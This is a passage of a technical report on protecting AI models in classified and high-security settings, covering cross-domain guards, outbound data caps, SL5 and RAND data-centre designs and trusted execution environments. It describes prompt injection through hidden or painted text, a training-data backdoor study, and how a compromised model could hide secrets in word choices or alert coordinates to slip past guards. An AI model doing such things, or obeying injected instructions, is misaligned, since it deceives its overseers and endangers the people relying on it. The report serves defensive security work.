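The central design rule is that filters should be redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and non-bypassable, which Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* shortens to "RAIN". The company's version is only indirect evidence of what the NSA requires, but the public catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, includes closely matching controls for redundant and independent filters and for linear filter pipelines.

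Redundant filters should be independent of each other. A solution that checks JPEG images should use two filters built on different suppliers' JPEG libraries and run them as separate processes, because two copies of the same library would have the same flaws. If each filter misses one hostile file in 100 and their failures are unrelated, the pair misses one in 10,000, but the second filter adds nothing if both miss the same files. This matters under NCSC's threat model, which assumes attackers who can find or buy flaws that nobody else knows about and use several in succession.

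The other two parts concern how the filters are arranged. In a linear pipeline, each filter's only output goes to the next filter, so no file can skip a check. Parallel branches for the same kind of data could let a file take a route that skips a filter.

The programme requires one-way hardware only for some connections. Route Fifty's *Security compliance and collaboration*, a trade-press commentary from 2020, reported that diodes would become mandatory by the end of 2021 where either side is a high-threat network such as the internet. Two classified networks could still exchange data without hardware one-way transfer. Owl Cyber Defense's *New rules for sharing data with high threat networks* adds that traffic needs a separate one-way hardware path in each direction, and that data returning to the high-threat network must pass through three independent filter pipelines.

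Both descriptions are second-hand, and the requirements have changed since 2020. Neither description makes clear whether an unclassified drone network counts as high-threat. It probably should, since an enemy can receive its radio signals and may capture the equipment. If it does count as high-threat, the video and the alerts each need their own diode.

### What the laboratory tests

A new or modified solution goes through what the NSA calls a lab-based security assessment, which Adam divides into five phases. The first two cover the request for testing and the length and funding of the tests. In the third, testers read the documentation, write a test plan and visit the developer. In the fourth, the developer delivers the system to the laboratory and trains the testers to use it, and the testers run the tests. In the fifth, they brief the vendor on the results, and the wider cross-domain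 community reviews the design.

A full assessment tests every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. A shorter "delta" assessment covers all changes since the previous test, and a regression assessment covers fixes for problems found in an earlier test. Rule sets have a separate test. After installation, testers may examine the system again on site, and the system needs re-accreditation every year.

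Adam expects a completely new solution to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars. He recommends buying one from the approved list, perhaps with a new rule set or schema. That advice suits the drone alert, which needs little more than a new schema. It suits AI models less well because a filter written around one model's output may not fit the next, and the Pentagon replaced most of its classified AI models within months in 2026.

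The NSA doesn't publish its findings, so there is no public figure for how often these systems fail. The assessment is still stricter than the testing most commercial security products get. But it checks whether the solution applies its policy, and a policy for video files may not cover how a video will affect an AI model.

### Well-formed files with harmful contents

Rebuilding a file works because most malware depends on exact binary content. The Australian guidance describes the ideal result as a file with the same meaning as the original but different bytes. This usually breaks an attack on a program that opens files, but an attack on an AI model can be in the meaning, which the filter is designed to keep.

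Format checks work best against code inside a model file. Developers have often shared model weights as Python "pickle" files, which can contain instructions that the loading program carries out. A hostile pickle file can therefore take over a computer as it loads, before anyone uses the model. A guard can reject pickle files and accept only a plain format such as safetensors, which holds a short header and the weights. The guard then checks that the sizes in the header add up to the length of the file, with no extra data.

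Besides its weights, a model comes with configuration files, a tokenizer that splits text into units, and sometimes its own program code. That code is meant to run, so a format check can't ensure that it's safe. Someone has to review it, or the high side has to use code already trusted there.

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it processes through the same channel, as text, so it may follow an instruction that appears in a document. Suppose a PDF contains white text on a white page telling the model to ignore reports about a certain bridge. A filter that converts each page to an image removes the hidden text, but one that extracts plain text passes it to the model, where it looks like any other sentence.

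An enemy can also write the order in ordinary black letters in the middle of a long report. Neither conversion removes it, because it is part of the report's text. In the drone example, if the imagery model can read text, someone could paint an order on the roof of a truck, and the video showing it would be genuine and correctly formed.

**Poisoned training data.** *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest test of training-data poisoning published to that date. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated each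 setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that models process. The documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish only when the trigger appeared, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor.

The poisoning attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens.

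A model of that size trains on about 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million is poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The chance of detection is higher for the smaller datasets that a ministry might import to adapt a finished model. With 250 poisoned items among 50,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five.

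The reviewer would still have to recognise the poisoned examples, which is easy with random tokens but not with images of trucks whose labels are slightly wrong. On the other hand, Souly and colleagues tested only a crude behaviour on models much smaller than today's largest, and left open whether the same small number of poisoned examples would be enough for bigger models or for subtler behaviour, such as writing flawed code.

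A model poisoned with a backdoor is stored as a file of numbers, like any other model. A filter can check that the file contains the right number of values and that each is valid, but it has no schema that distinguishes a good model from a backdoored one. Rounding the values would destroy a message hidden in their last digits, but it would probably leave a backdoor in place, along with everything else the model had learned.

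A digital signature helps against tampering in transit because it can show that the file is the one the company released, but it can't show whether an attacker had already tampered with the company's training data. Testers on the high side can first try the model on thousands of images, but a backdoored model may pass every test if none of the images contains the trigger, such as a particular mark painted on a vehicle.

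Even behind an inward diode, such a model could overlook every truck with that mark.

### What the SL5 draft requires for imported data

Thiergart and colleagues count all of this as hostile content and want organisations to screen everything a model might take in, including prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. New data must be held in a staging area physically separate from the internal network, where automatic detectors examine it. Anything that fails goes into quarantine. Training data and infrastructure code get stricter thresholds than less risky material.

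The draft says that "robust adversarial content detection remains an open research problem" and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It leaves open whether good enough detection is achievable at all, and recommends that organisations fund research in the meantime.

The staging area is still useful because it gives defenders a place to find the attack before it reaches the model, and it limits what a file can touch while it is held there. Hardware helps keep unscreened data out, but the decision to let data in comes from software described as inadequate in its own specification.

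The draft's overview requires both automatic detection and human review before data leaves staging, but its detailed control requires people to review only what the detectors have quarantined, or just a sample of it. Under the detailed control, reviewers would not see an attack that the detectors missed.

Adding more detectors for hostile text may not help as much as adding more JPEG filters. Programmers who write separate JPEG libraries are likely to make different mistakes, but detectors trained on similar examples may well miss the same new kind of hostile text. An attacker who has a copy of one detector can also practise on it. The "independent" part of the NSA's design rule is therefore harder to satisfy when checking meaning than when checking format.

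### An alert and a paragraph

A related problem arises on the downward path, where the imagery model now has a match to report to a unit that isn't cleared to see the records behind it. The officials in charge could allow the model to send a fixed-field alert such as this one.

| Field | Permitted values | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Any minute in the past hour | 60 |
| Position | A 10-metre square within a 10 km by 10 km area | 1,000,000 |
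| Vehicle type | One of 16 codes | 16 |
| Number of vehicles | 1 to 50 | 50 |
| Classification | Unclassified | 1 |

When messages follow a set form, a guard can check every field completely. More importantly, officials can decide once, in advance, that any message of that form is fit for release, so the guard only has to confirm that a message has the form. A classification field adds protection only if something other than the model fills it in, since a compromised model could mark anything as unclassified.

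Suppose the model writes prose instead: "Four trucks of the type delivered to the northern brigade last month have stopped at the bridge, about where we expected them." The unit learns slightly more about the trucks, but the message also reveals that someone knows about the delivery and had warning of the route, perhaps from an intercepted message or an informant.

No word in that sentence is secret, so a filter that searches for forbidden words would not stop this accidental leak. The Australian guidance warns that such filters will not stop deliberate leaks either. To catch the leak, a guard would need access to the classified records and would have to work out what a reader could infer from the sentence. Another AI model might attempt this, but it would need access to the same secrets and could fail in the same ways as the first model.

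Prose also has more room for hidden messages. A compromised model can send one bit by choosing between "stopped" and "halted", and a paragraph with 30 such choices can carry 30 bits without looking odd. Nine such paragraphs could carry a 256-bit encryption key. According to the Australian guidance, there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data within valid data, so a cross-domain solution that handles complex formats can only reduce how much data these hidden channels can carry.

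The alert can also carry hidden data. The table allows 48 billion different messages, or about 35 bits each. To keep its alerts believable, a model could alter only the last digit of each map coordinate, which gives 100 combinations, or 6.6 bits. At 200 alerts a day, leaking a one-terabyte set of weights this way would take more than 16 million years, but leaking the encryption key would take only 39 alerts, or less than five hours.

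So a narrow format protects large secrets very well and short ones only partly. The guard can close this channel by rounding every position to the nearest 100 metres, which makes the alerts less precise. It can also limit the number of alerts per hour, as some data-centre designs limit outbound data on a larger scale to protect weights.

Two weaknesses remain even if the model is honest. The guard cannot check whether there are really four trucks at the bridge. And if it examines one message at a time, it will miss what individually harmless alerts may reveal together. An enemy who collected them for a month could notice that the system always recognises one brigade's vehicles and never another's, and work out which units the classified records cover.

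### Narrow formats, reviewers and separate models

Despite these limits, an organisation can use AI across a boundary by arranging the work so that the guard's checks are simpler, though each arrangement has a drawback.

A narrow message format drops any information it has no field for. If the model detects that the trucks are carrying bridge-building equipment and the format has no code for that, the unit won't learn this until officials approve a new format. People under pressure will ask for a free-text "remarks" field, which would bring back most of the problem the narrow format was meant to solve.

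To recover some readability, a system can send only the fixed fields to the low side, where a second model turns them into sentences. The second model has never had access to the secret records, so it cannot leak them, but it may add incorrect details.

Material that no rule can settle usually goes to human reviewers, who must know the subject well enough to recognise a secret. According to the Australian guidance, people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and become less reliable as the material gets longer or more frequent. A language model increases both length and frequency. At two minutes each, 500 paragraphs a day would take almost 17 hours to read, which is more than two people's full working days. Urgent material, such as an alert about moving trucks, may be out of date before anyone reviews it.

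Reviewers can do more good by handling less frequent decisions, such as approving an alert format once or examining a new set of training data before it enters the system. They can leave individual messages to the guard.

The last arrangement is to run a separate model for each classification level and give each one only data from its own level or below. An unclassified model then has no secrets to reveal, so its output does not need to be restricted. But the low-side model in the drone example could detect trucks without being able to identify whose they were, which was the reason for consulting the classified records. The organisation must also buy, import, test and update several copies.

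The alternative is a single system that holds data at every classification level and controls what each user may see. The Australian guidance describes such systems as necessarily complex and very hard to assure, and its 2021 revision stated that there were no authorised ones in Australia.

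## Data-centre designs that cap how fast data can leave

An outbound cap limits how fast data can leave a network, regardless of content, whereas a guard examines the content itself. The cap relies on the difference in size between the weights of a large AI model, which can fill a terabyte or more, and a written answer, which fills a few kilobytes. If the only link out of a data centre is just fast enough for the answers, a thief would need months or years to send the weights over it, even if nobody noticed.

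### A slow link out

The limit has to be in the hardware. A network switch can usually hold traffic to a chosen rate, but an attacker who takes over the switch can change that setting. A transmitter with a fixed clock and no faster mode could serve as a physical cap, sending a million bits per second however much data the software on the secret side supplies.

Only the outbound direction needs to be slow. If a site has two diodes, the inward one can run at 10 Gbit/s and the outward one at 1 Mbit/s. A one-terabyte model then arrives in minutes but would take about three months to leave.

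The time a theft takes is

t = S / (rB)

where S is the size of the stolen data in bits after compression, B is the cap in bits per second, and r is the share of the cap that the thief can use. The worst case for the defender is r = 1, when the thief has the whole link. The table shows three thefts at 1 Mbit/s with r = 1.

| Stolen data | Size in bits | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1 TB | 8 × 10¹² | about 93 days |
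| Model for a field device, 4 GB | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | about 9 hours |
| Secret report, 10 kB | 80,000 | under 0.1 second |

A cap at this speed protects the large model but not the field model or the report. Someone could copy out the field model in one night. Lowering the cap to 10 kbit/s would extend that to 37 days, but copying out the report would still take only eight seconds.

An outbound cap does little against most thefts of the knowledge of how to build a model, because that knowledge is also small. A model's architecture, the structure that exists before training, can leave over a network or in an engineer's head (RAND, 2024). RAND therefore confined that study to weights and later published a separate framework for the ideas behind AI systems. RAND counts 44 ways to attack such ideas, and the framework, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026),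 describes measures that extend to remote work, travel and communication.

### How low the cap can go

The cap has to leave room for legitimate work. Suppose 1,000 analysts each receive 100 answers a day, each 500 words long (about 3 kilobytes). That comes to 2.4 billion bits a day, an average of 28 kbit/s. A cap of 100 kbit/s would allow for busy hours, and stealing the one-terabyte model through it would take two and a half years. For a million users with the same habits, the cap would have to be 100 Mbit/s, and the theft would take about 22 hours.

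This may explain part of a heated dispute over output limits among the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed. Some considered the limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different services. A public chatbot sends out so much text that a useful cap would probably cripple it, but a secret network with a few thousand users could manage with a very low one.

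The cap a system needs depends as much on the kind of output as on the number of users. The fixed-field alerts in the drone example would fit under almost any cap. If the unit in the field wanted the video back with the trucks outlined, a single stream could need several megabits per second, and the cap would have to rise.

Thiergart and colleagues state this condition in the SL5 draft. Their cap assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and they require other controls where this is false. They also suggest ways to send less. Many models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a program inside the protected area can remove it. Other programs can combine results or extract only the necessary part. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can also move inside the boundary, so their traffic never crosses it.

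### Smaller copies and several exits

S is the size of the smallest copy that the thief would find useful, which may be much smaller than the file on disk. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, note that AI data centres have moved from 32-bit and 64-bit numbers to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones. A thief can round the numbers further. A one-terabyte model with 16-bit weights shrinks to 250 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which cuts the time needed to steal it from 93 days to 23. The copy will probably be somewhat worse than the original but may still be good enough for a spy.

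The amount of data a thief needs falls even more if the secret model is an adapted version of a public one. Guo and Tomlinson describe how organisations take an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and train it further on their own data. The thief then needs only the difference between the two models. Developers often store this difference as an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original. Copying out a 100-megabyte adapter over a 1 Mbit/s link would take 13 minutes, and the adapter would contain whatever the model had learned from classified data. A ministry that works this way should base its cap on the adapter's size, and may find that no practical cap is low enough.

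If several sites hold the same model, a thief with access to all of them can take a different part from each. Ten sites with separate 1 Mbit/s links give the thief 10 Mbit/s in total, which cuts the transfer time from 93 days to a little over nine. Operators therefore have to cap the combined rate across all copies.

Slowing a theft is more useful when models are replaced quickly. If models were replaced at the pace of the Pentagon's 2026 migration, a thief who needed two and a half years to extract one would end up with a model that nobody used any more. But an old model can still be dangerous in enemy hands, particularly if it reveals how a military recognises targets.

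### Weights hidden in answers

An attacker who controls the machine next to the link can use all of the link's capacity, unless someone notices that the answers have stopped. To stay hidden, the attacker has to leave most of the traffic unchanged, which lowers r. In the earlier example, a compromised model hid 30 bits in a paragraph by choosing between synonyms. A 100-word paragraph takes up about 4,800 bits, so r is about 0.006. Even on a full 1 Mbit/s link, sending out the one-terabyte model would then take about 40 years. The attack would also need compromised software to feed the model its own weights, which a model can't normally read.

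Small secrets can still leak under a cap. The 10-kilobyte report would fit into about 2,700 such paragraphs, so a system that produces 500 paragraphs a day could leak it in less than six days while its traffic looked normal. A cap and a guard therefore serve different purposes, and a site that holds both weights and secret documents needs both.

Attackers may also steal weights through functions that researchers legitimately use. RAND gives the example of a program that returns any single weight by its number, which an attacker could run billions of times to copy the whole model. A function that lets researchers test the model against any measure of error they choose can also leak the weights. RAND recommends narrow interfaces, such as one that takes in text and returns only text or the probabilities of the next word. An outbound cap slows all these attacks because the results still have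 to pass through the link.

### Copying a model through its answers

The cap is much weaker against distillation, in which an attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The attacker never touches the weights and takes only ordinary output, which the cap has to let through. Guo and Tomlinson describe the resulting model as a smaller, cheaper one that mimics the original, and refer to cases that Anthropic has flagged.

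The attacker needs more answers to copy more of the model's behaviour. At 3 kilobytes each, 300,000 answers come to less than a gigabyte and would take two hours to cross a 1 Mbit/s link, or 20 hours at 100 kbit/s. The copy would probably be worse than the original in many ways, but it could be good enough for a narrow task, such as predicting which camouflage the imagery model fails to recognise.

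Limits on each user work better here. An analyst who may ask 100 questions a day would need more than eight years to collect 300,000 answers. RAND recommends limiting queries per login, and Guo and Tomlinson want operators to log every query and response to spot suspicious patterns. Both measures depend on software and correct accounts, so an attacker who controls many logins can get around the limit. On a secret network the attacker needs an insider or a hacked account to ask any questions, which makes distillation harder than against a public service. Removing the intermediate reasoning from answers probably helps too, because it leaves the copying model less to learn from.

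### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND study defines five levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and lists minimum measures for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table shows some of the measures relevant to weight theft.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Selected measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, encryption where practical |
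| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | Weights only on servers, stronger encryption |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, formally verified key hardware, eight independent layers |

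RAND introduces hardware caps at SL4 because, at that level, it no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points. An attacker has to break through each independent layer, but eight layers help less if one corrupt administrator can switch off five of them.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts agreed far less about the top levels than about the bottom ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the strongest states. The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often a system built to SL4 or SL5 would resist such operations.

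RAND also recommended new AI devices modelled on hardware security modules, sealed boxes that use secret keys without releasing them. An AI version would answer questions but have no function that releases the weights.

### What an air gap protects

Complete isolation has benefits besides preventing model weights from leaving. Viggh and Tsagaratos cite Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT, as an example of what can happen when staff send sensitive material to an outside service. They also mention data protection laws and the danger of relying on foreign companies for intelligence and decision support. An organisation that runs the model on its own isolated network keeps control of the service.

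Their other arguments for isolation are weaker. They warn that models from commercial providers may have hidden biases that influence reports or decisions, but a bias is in the weights, so an organisation that imports the same model imports the bias too. They also warn that attackers may slip instructions into the text a model reads. An air gap makes this harder for an outsider, but hostile text can still arrive in documents that staff import.

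A model that nobody outside the data centre can query is of little use to a unit in the field. The two proposals from 2026 address this problem differently.

### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote its draft standard with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues describe version 0.1, published in March 2026, as preliminary. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The complete standard will build on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6.

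In this design, researchers work on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside networks. It contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, inference and research on a model's inner workings all take place inside an enclave. The cap on outbound data applies at the boundary between the enclave and the rest of the SL5 Network, so a thief would have to get the weights past the cap and then out of the wider network.

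A researcher who wants to run new code on the model writes it outside the enclave. Others test the code, and someone with authority signs it before it enters. The enclave runs only code with a valid signature, and nobody is allowed to write and run code there interactively. When an AI model designs an experiment and writes the program for it, the program runs in a confined environment on the wider network, where researchers can work faster without exposing the weights.

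An enclave must fit in a single facility and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. Data too large to send under the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. A courier who delivers one terabyte a day moves data at an average of 93 Mbit/s, or 93 times the cap in the example. The drives are therefore the obvious way to steal a model, so handling them securely matters as much as capping the link. Under the draft, two people must approve operations on weights, and at least one of them must be a specially vetted custodian.

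This rule could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally have to exchange gradients, the calculated corrections to the weights, very often. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as an idea to explore, that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day on a drive. The rule matters less to a ministry that imports finished models, since it can deliver a copy to each site once and leave it there.

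**Links between sites.** The SL5 Network may connect several buildings, including city offices, as long as the links are encrypted and every building meets the physical requirements. The network is air-gapped from other networks, but some of its traffic travels through places its owner doesn't control. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers so that they are unlikely to share a flaw. Governments can use devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the draft's minimum. Guo and Tomlinson warn that connections between AI data centres give attackers a place to intercept traffic or insert themselves into it.

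**Rooms, racks and staff.** The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and windows and wireless devices are forbidden. Machines in an enclave sit in shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, to keep data from bypassing the cap by radio. Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The organisation rechecks staff every 13 to 18 months, checking those with the most access most often.

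### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues haven't chosen a value for the cap. The right value depends on the size of the model and the attacker the organisation expects, and the calculations above show how much it changes with the number of users and with what a thief would accept as a useful copy. Without a number, an organisation could call a very fast link capped and still claim to follow the design.

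They also doubt that long links between sites can ever be safe from the strongest states, even with several encryptors. If they can't, large transfers would have to go by courier. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help, and may not judge their own buildings strictly enough. A military owner already has security clearances and official inspectors for this. Detecting hostile content remains an unsolved problem for both.

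The draft leaves open some questions that could change the whole layout of a facility, including whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building and how much shielding each rack requires. It also gives no design for backup encryptors, which a site needs because a failed encryptor stops all traffic.

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding that they need it. Switching that quickly is realistic only if the buildings and chips are already in place. IAPS, a policy research group, also argues for starting early in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, because adding protection after construction is harder and more expensive. It judges that planned AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and expects companies to spend too little on security because others bear part of the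 cost of a breach.

There is little official guidance to fill the gaps. In a draft published in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson wrote that AI data centres lacked established security standards and best practices. They mention that high-security sites can limit the speed of their gateways, but they don't give a rate or specify that hardware should enforce the limit. They leave buildings, staff and supply chains to other work. NIST guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve.

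### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a facility used only for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. Its builders would include only the functions that inference needs, whereas most secure data centres start with general-purpose computers and add controls.

The centre is divided into strictly separated partitions, and diodes let data move between them in only one direction. In the drone example, one partition might receive the video, a second run the model and a third send the alerts. An attacker who took over software in the first partition could pass data to the model but could not read the weights back. The outward diode would still need a cap on its data rate or a strict guard.

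RAND also wants formal verification of the protocols that the partitions use to exchange messages. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design obeys a stated rule for every possible message, whereas testing checks only some messages. The rule might be that the model's partition releases only finished answers. Such proofs are practical only for small designs, which is one reason to leave out every unnecessary function. A proof also covers only the stated rule, so if the rule allows free text, that text can still contain hidden data.

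*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026), an earlier account of the work, shows how the design became so narrow. The method starts with the losses the owner most wants to avoid, then removes every step and feature the facility can do without. Comer and Young compared the data centre to a factory and concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems had limited potential. Their design at that stage had fixed software and no networking, tolerated delays and interruptions, and needed very few people on site.

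By August, RAND described the drawbacks as limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and acknowledged that these would rule out many uses. An analyst could not give the model a web search tool or connect it to a live database. If the enemy began using a new type of truck, the imagery model might keep missing it until staff had approved and installed a new version. Technicians could not simply walk in or log in from outside to repair a fault.

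RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a surprising choice because the design described in March allowed for delays and interruptions. The centres could suit planning before a disaster, or questions that can wait an hour, better than a live feed of moving vehicles. The drone alerts would need a faster version or a less isolated system.

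### Whether such centres can be built now

RAND says organisations can build these centres today with proven technologies. Five months earlier, Thiergart and colleagues listed security features that commercial AI chips still lacked and were unsure whether suitable chips would arrive in time. Both documents use the label SL5, so the claims appear to conflict.

The draft requires chips that protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over the host computer. Thiergart and colleagues say NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't do this on their own, because they depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code. They want the AI chip to control its own memory and block access even by an administrator.

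The draft also describes a "composition attack", which combines operations that are each harmless and approved. One operation might copy part of the memory to a temporary area, and another might send that area's contents to the host computer. Each has a valid signature, but together they release weights. The chip could check that operations run only in an approved order, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does. Alternatively, developers could merge many operations into a few large programs and verify each one in advance, without waiting for new chips. This takes more work, and the draft leaves open whether it is feasible for training and research.

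RAND's centre would probably need these features less. It runs the same software every day, so its builders can fix the order of operations when they design it and verify far fewer programs. It also has few people on site and no ordinary network connection, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to take over the host computer. The SL5 draft's design has to protect a working laboratory where people train models, change code and study weights, which all give an attacker more opportunities.

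The two documents therefore concern different facilities, though both are meant to stop the same attackers. This reading fits RAND's 2024 conclusion that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. RAND called for special-purpose devices to serve models in use, and the 2026 centre follows that advice by omitting the internet connection and most general-purpose functions.

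That makes the claim plausible for a narrow service, but only the components are proven. Somebody still has to show that they work together, and RAND asks interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototypes. A narrow purpose also doesn't solve every problem with the chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass all its other protections. Diodes and a slow outbound link would make it harder to get stolen weights out through such a chip, but they would not stop it from giving wrong answers.

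A defence ministry that only wants answers from a finished model could reasonably start with a RAND prototype. If it also wants to retrain the model every week on new intelligence, it needs something closer to a Weight Enclave and will also have to deal with the missing chip features.

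## How trusted execution environments protect a running model

Diodes, guards and outbound caps control what crosses the edge of a network. Inside that edge, a running model normally sits unencrypted in memory, along with users' questions and the documents it reads. A system administrator, or malware with an administrator's rights, can read that memory. In a Federal News Network commentary, Anand Kashyap points out that an air gap does not prevent this, because someone with a console login doesn't need an outside connection. Kashyap runs Fortanix, a company with products in this field, but his technical point is correct.

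According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, methods for computing directly on encrypted data are not yet practical for AI models. The system must therefore decrypt the weights and prompts to run the model, and a TEE confines that step to hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read.

### From start-up to answer

Suppose the imagery model in the drone example runs on a server with an AMD main processor and an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. The disk holds the weights only in encrypted form.

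The server's hypervisor first starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual computer whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. On the AMD chip, a small separate processor generates a key for the new machine, and circuits in the memory controller encrypt whatever the machine writes to memory. Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from replacing a page of memory with an older copy, so the chip also keeps a table of which page belongs where and checks it when software uses memory (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). At this step, the owner of the weights has to trust AMD's circuits and firmware, but not the hypervisor or the people who run it.

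While the virtual machine loads, the same small processor measures it by computing a running fingerprint:

dₙ = SHA-384(dₙ₋₁, hₙ, aₙ, tₙ, pₙ)

Here dₙ is the fingerprint after page n, hₙ is a hash of the page's contents, and aₙ, tₙ and pₙ are the page's address, type and access permissions. SHA-384 is a standard function that turns any data into a 384-bit value. Each fingerprint is computed from the previous one, so changing a single byte of the measured contents, or loading the pages in another order, changes the final fingerprint. The measurement typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, operating system kernel and start-up settings. It does not cover files loaded later, so the measured software has to check those.

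The chip then signs a report of about one kilobyte that contains the fingerprint. It derives the signing key from secrets fused into the silicon and from the firmware version. The virtual machine can add 64 bytes of its own, such as a random number from whoever is checking, to prove that the report is new, or a hash of a public key that the machine has just created. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra stage in Intel's process. The processor protects its measurements with an authentication code, and a separate Intel program checks that code before signing the final report, so that program is also part of the trusted computing base.

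The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and in confidential mode it switches off its debugging port and the performance counters that might reveal what it is doing. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU's firmware. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU also produces a signed report on itself, and programs can run on it only after that report passes a check.

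The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data with the session key and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it. An administrator can read the bounce buffer but sees only ciphertext. Each message carries an authentication tag, and both ends keep a message counter, so an altered or repeated message fails to decrypt. The GPU holds the weights unencrypted in its own memory and blocks the host from accessing it. If the model needs several GPUs, Blackwell chips encrypt the links between them. The previous generation, Hopper, leaves that traffic unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode.

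This protection requires trusting NVIDIA's hardware, firmware and driver, and outsiders can check only part of it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes an attempt to work out how the system operates from scattered documents and experiments. The only open-source component was one part of the driver, and the researchers had to speculate about parts their experiments could not reach.

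To get the key that decrypts the weights, the virtual machine then sends its evidence and its new public key to a key service, which checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones. If they match, the service encrypts the weights key with that public key and sends it back. The host relays the encrypted key but cannot decrypt it. NVIDIA describes the same sequence, in which the key goes straight into protected memory and the host never has access to the unencrypted model.

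The key service becomes one of the most sensitive parts of the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who takes over a cloud administrator's account could gain access to the weights with a simple change to the service's rules. They recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline until someone needs to load the weights. A classified network that restarts its model once a month could keep the service offline nearly all the time.

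The program that sends the video can check the virtual machine's report in the same way and encrypt the frames so that only that machine can read them. The virtual machine encrypts its answer as well. In the drone example, the alert has to be decrypted before it reaches the guard, so the computer that prepares alerts for release can read them, but it never needs the model's weights.

### A company's weights on government machines

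TEEs appeal to both sides when a company's model runs on a government's servers, because the company wants to stop the government from copying its weights and the government wants to keep its data private from the company. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers the technology for both on-premises machines and clouds. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the responsibilities roughly as follows.

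| Party | Others trust it to | It should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Company that owns the model | Define the approved software | The ministry's stored data or logs |
| Ministry that owns the data | Decide what data may enter and what the logs may keep | Weights or their keys |
| Server administrators | Launch the machines correctly and keep them running | Weights, keys or decrypted memory |
| Operator of the key service | Apply the release rules and record each release | Control of the servers |

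The program inside the virtual machine handles both sides' secrets unencrypted, so whoever writes it could make it leak either side's. NVIDIA says its technology does not protect against a malicious software image from the model provider. The ministry therefore has to know what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the company and the server operator share the source code or publish it. The program should be a generic loader with no secrets of its own, so the company can show it to the ministry without revealing the model.

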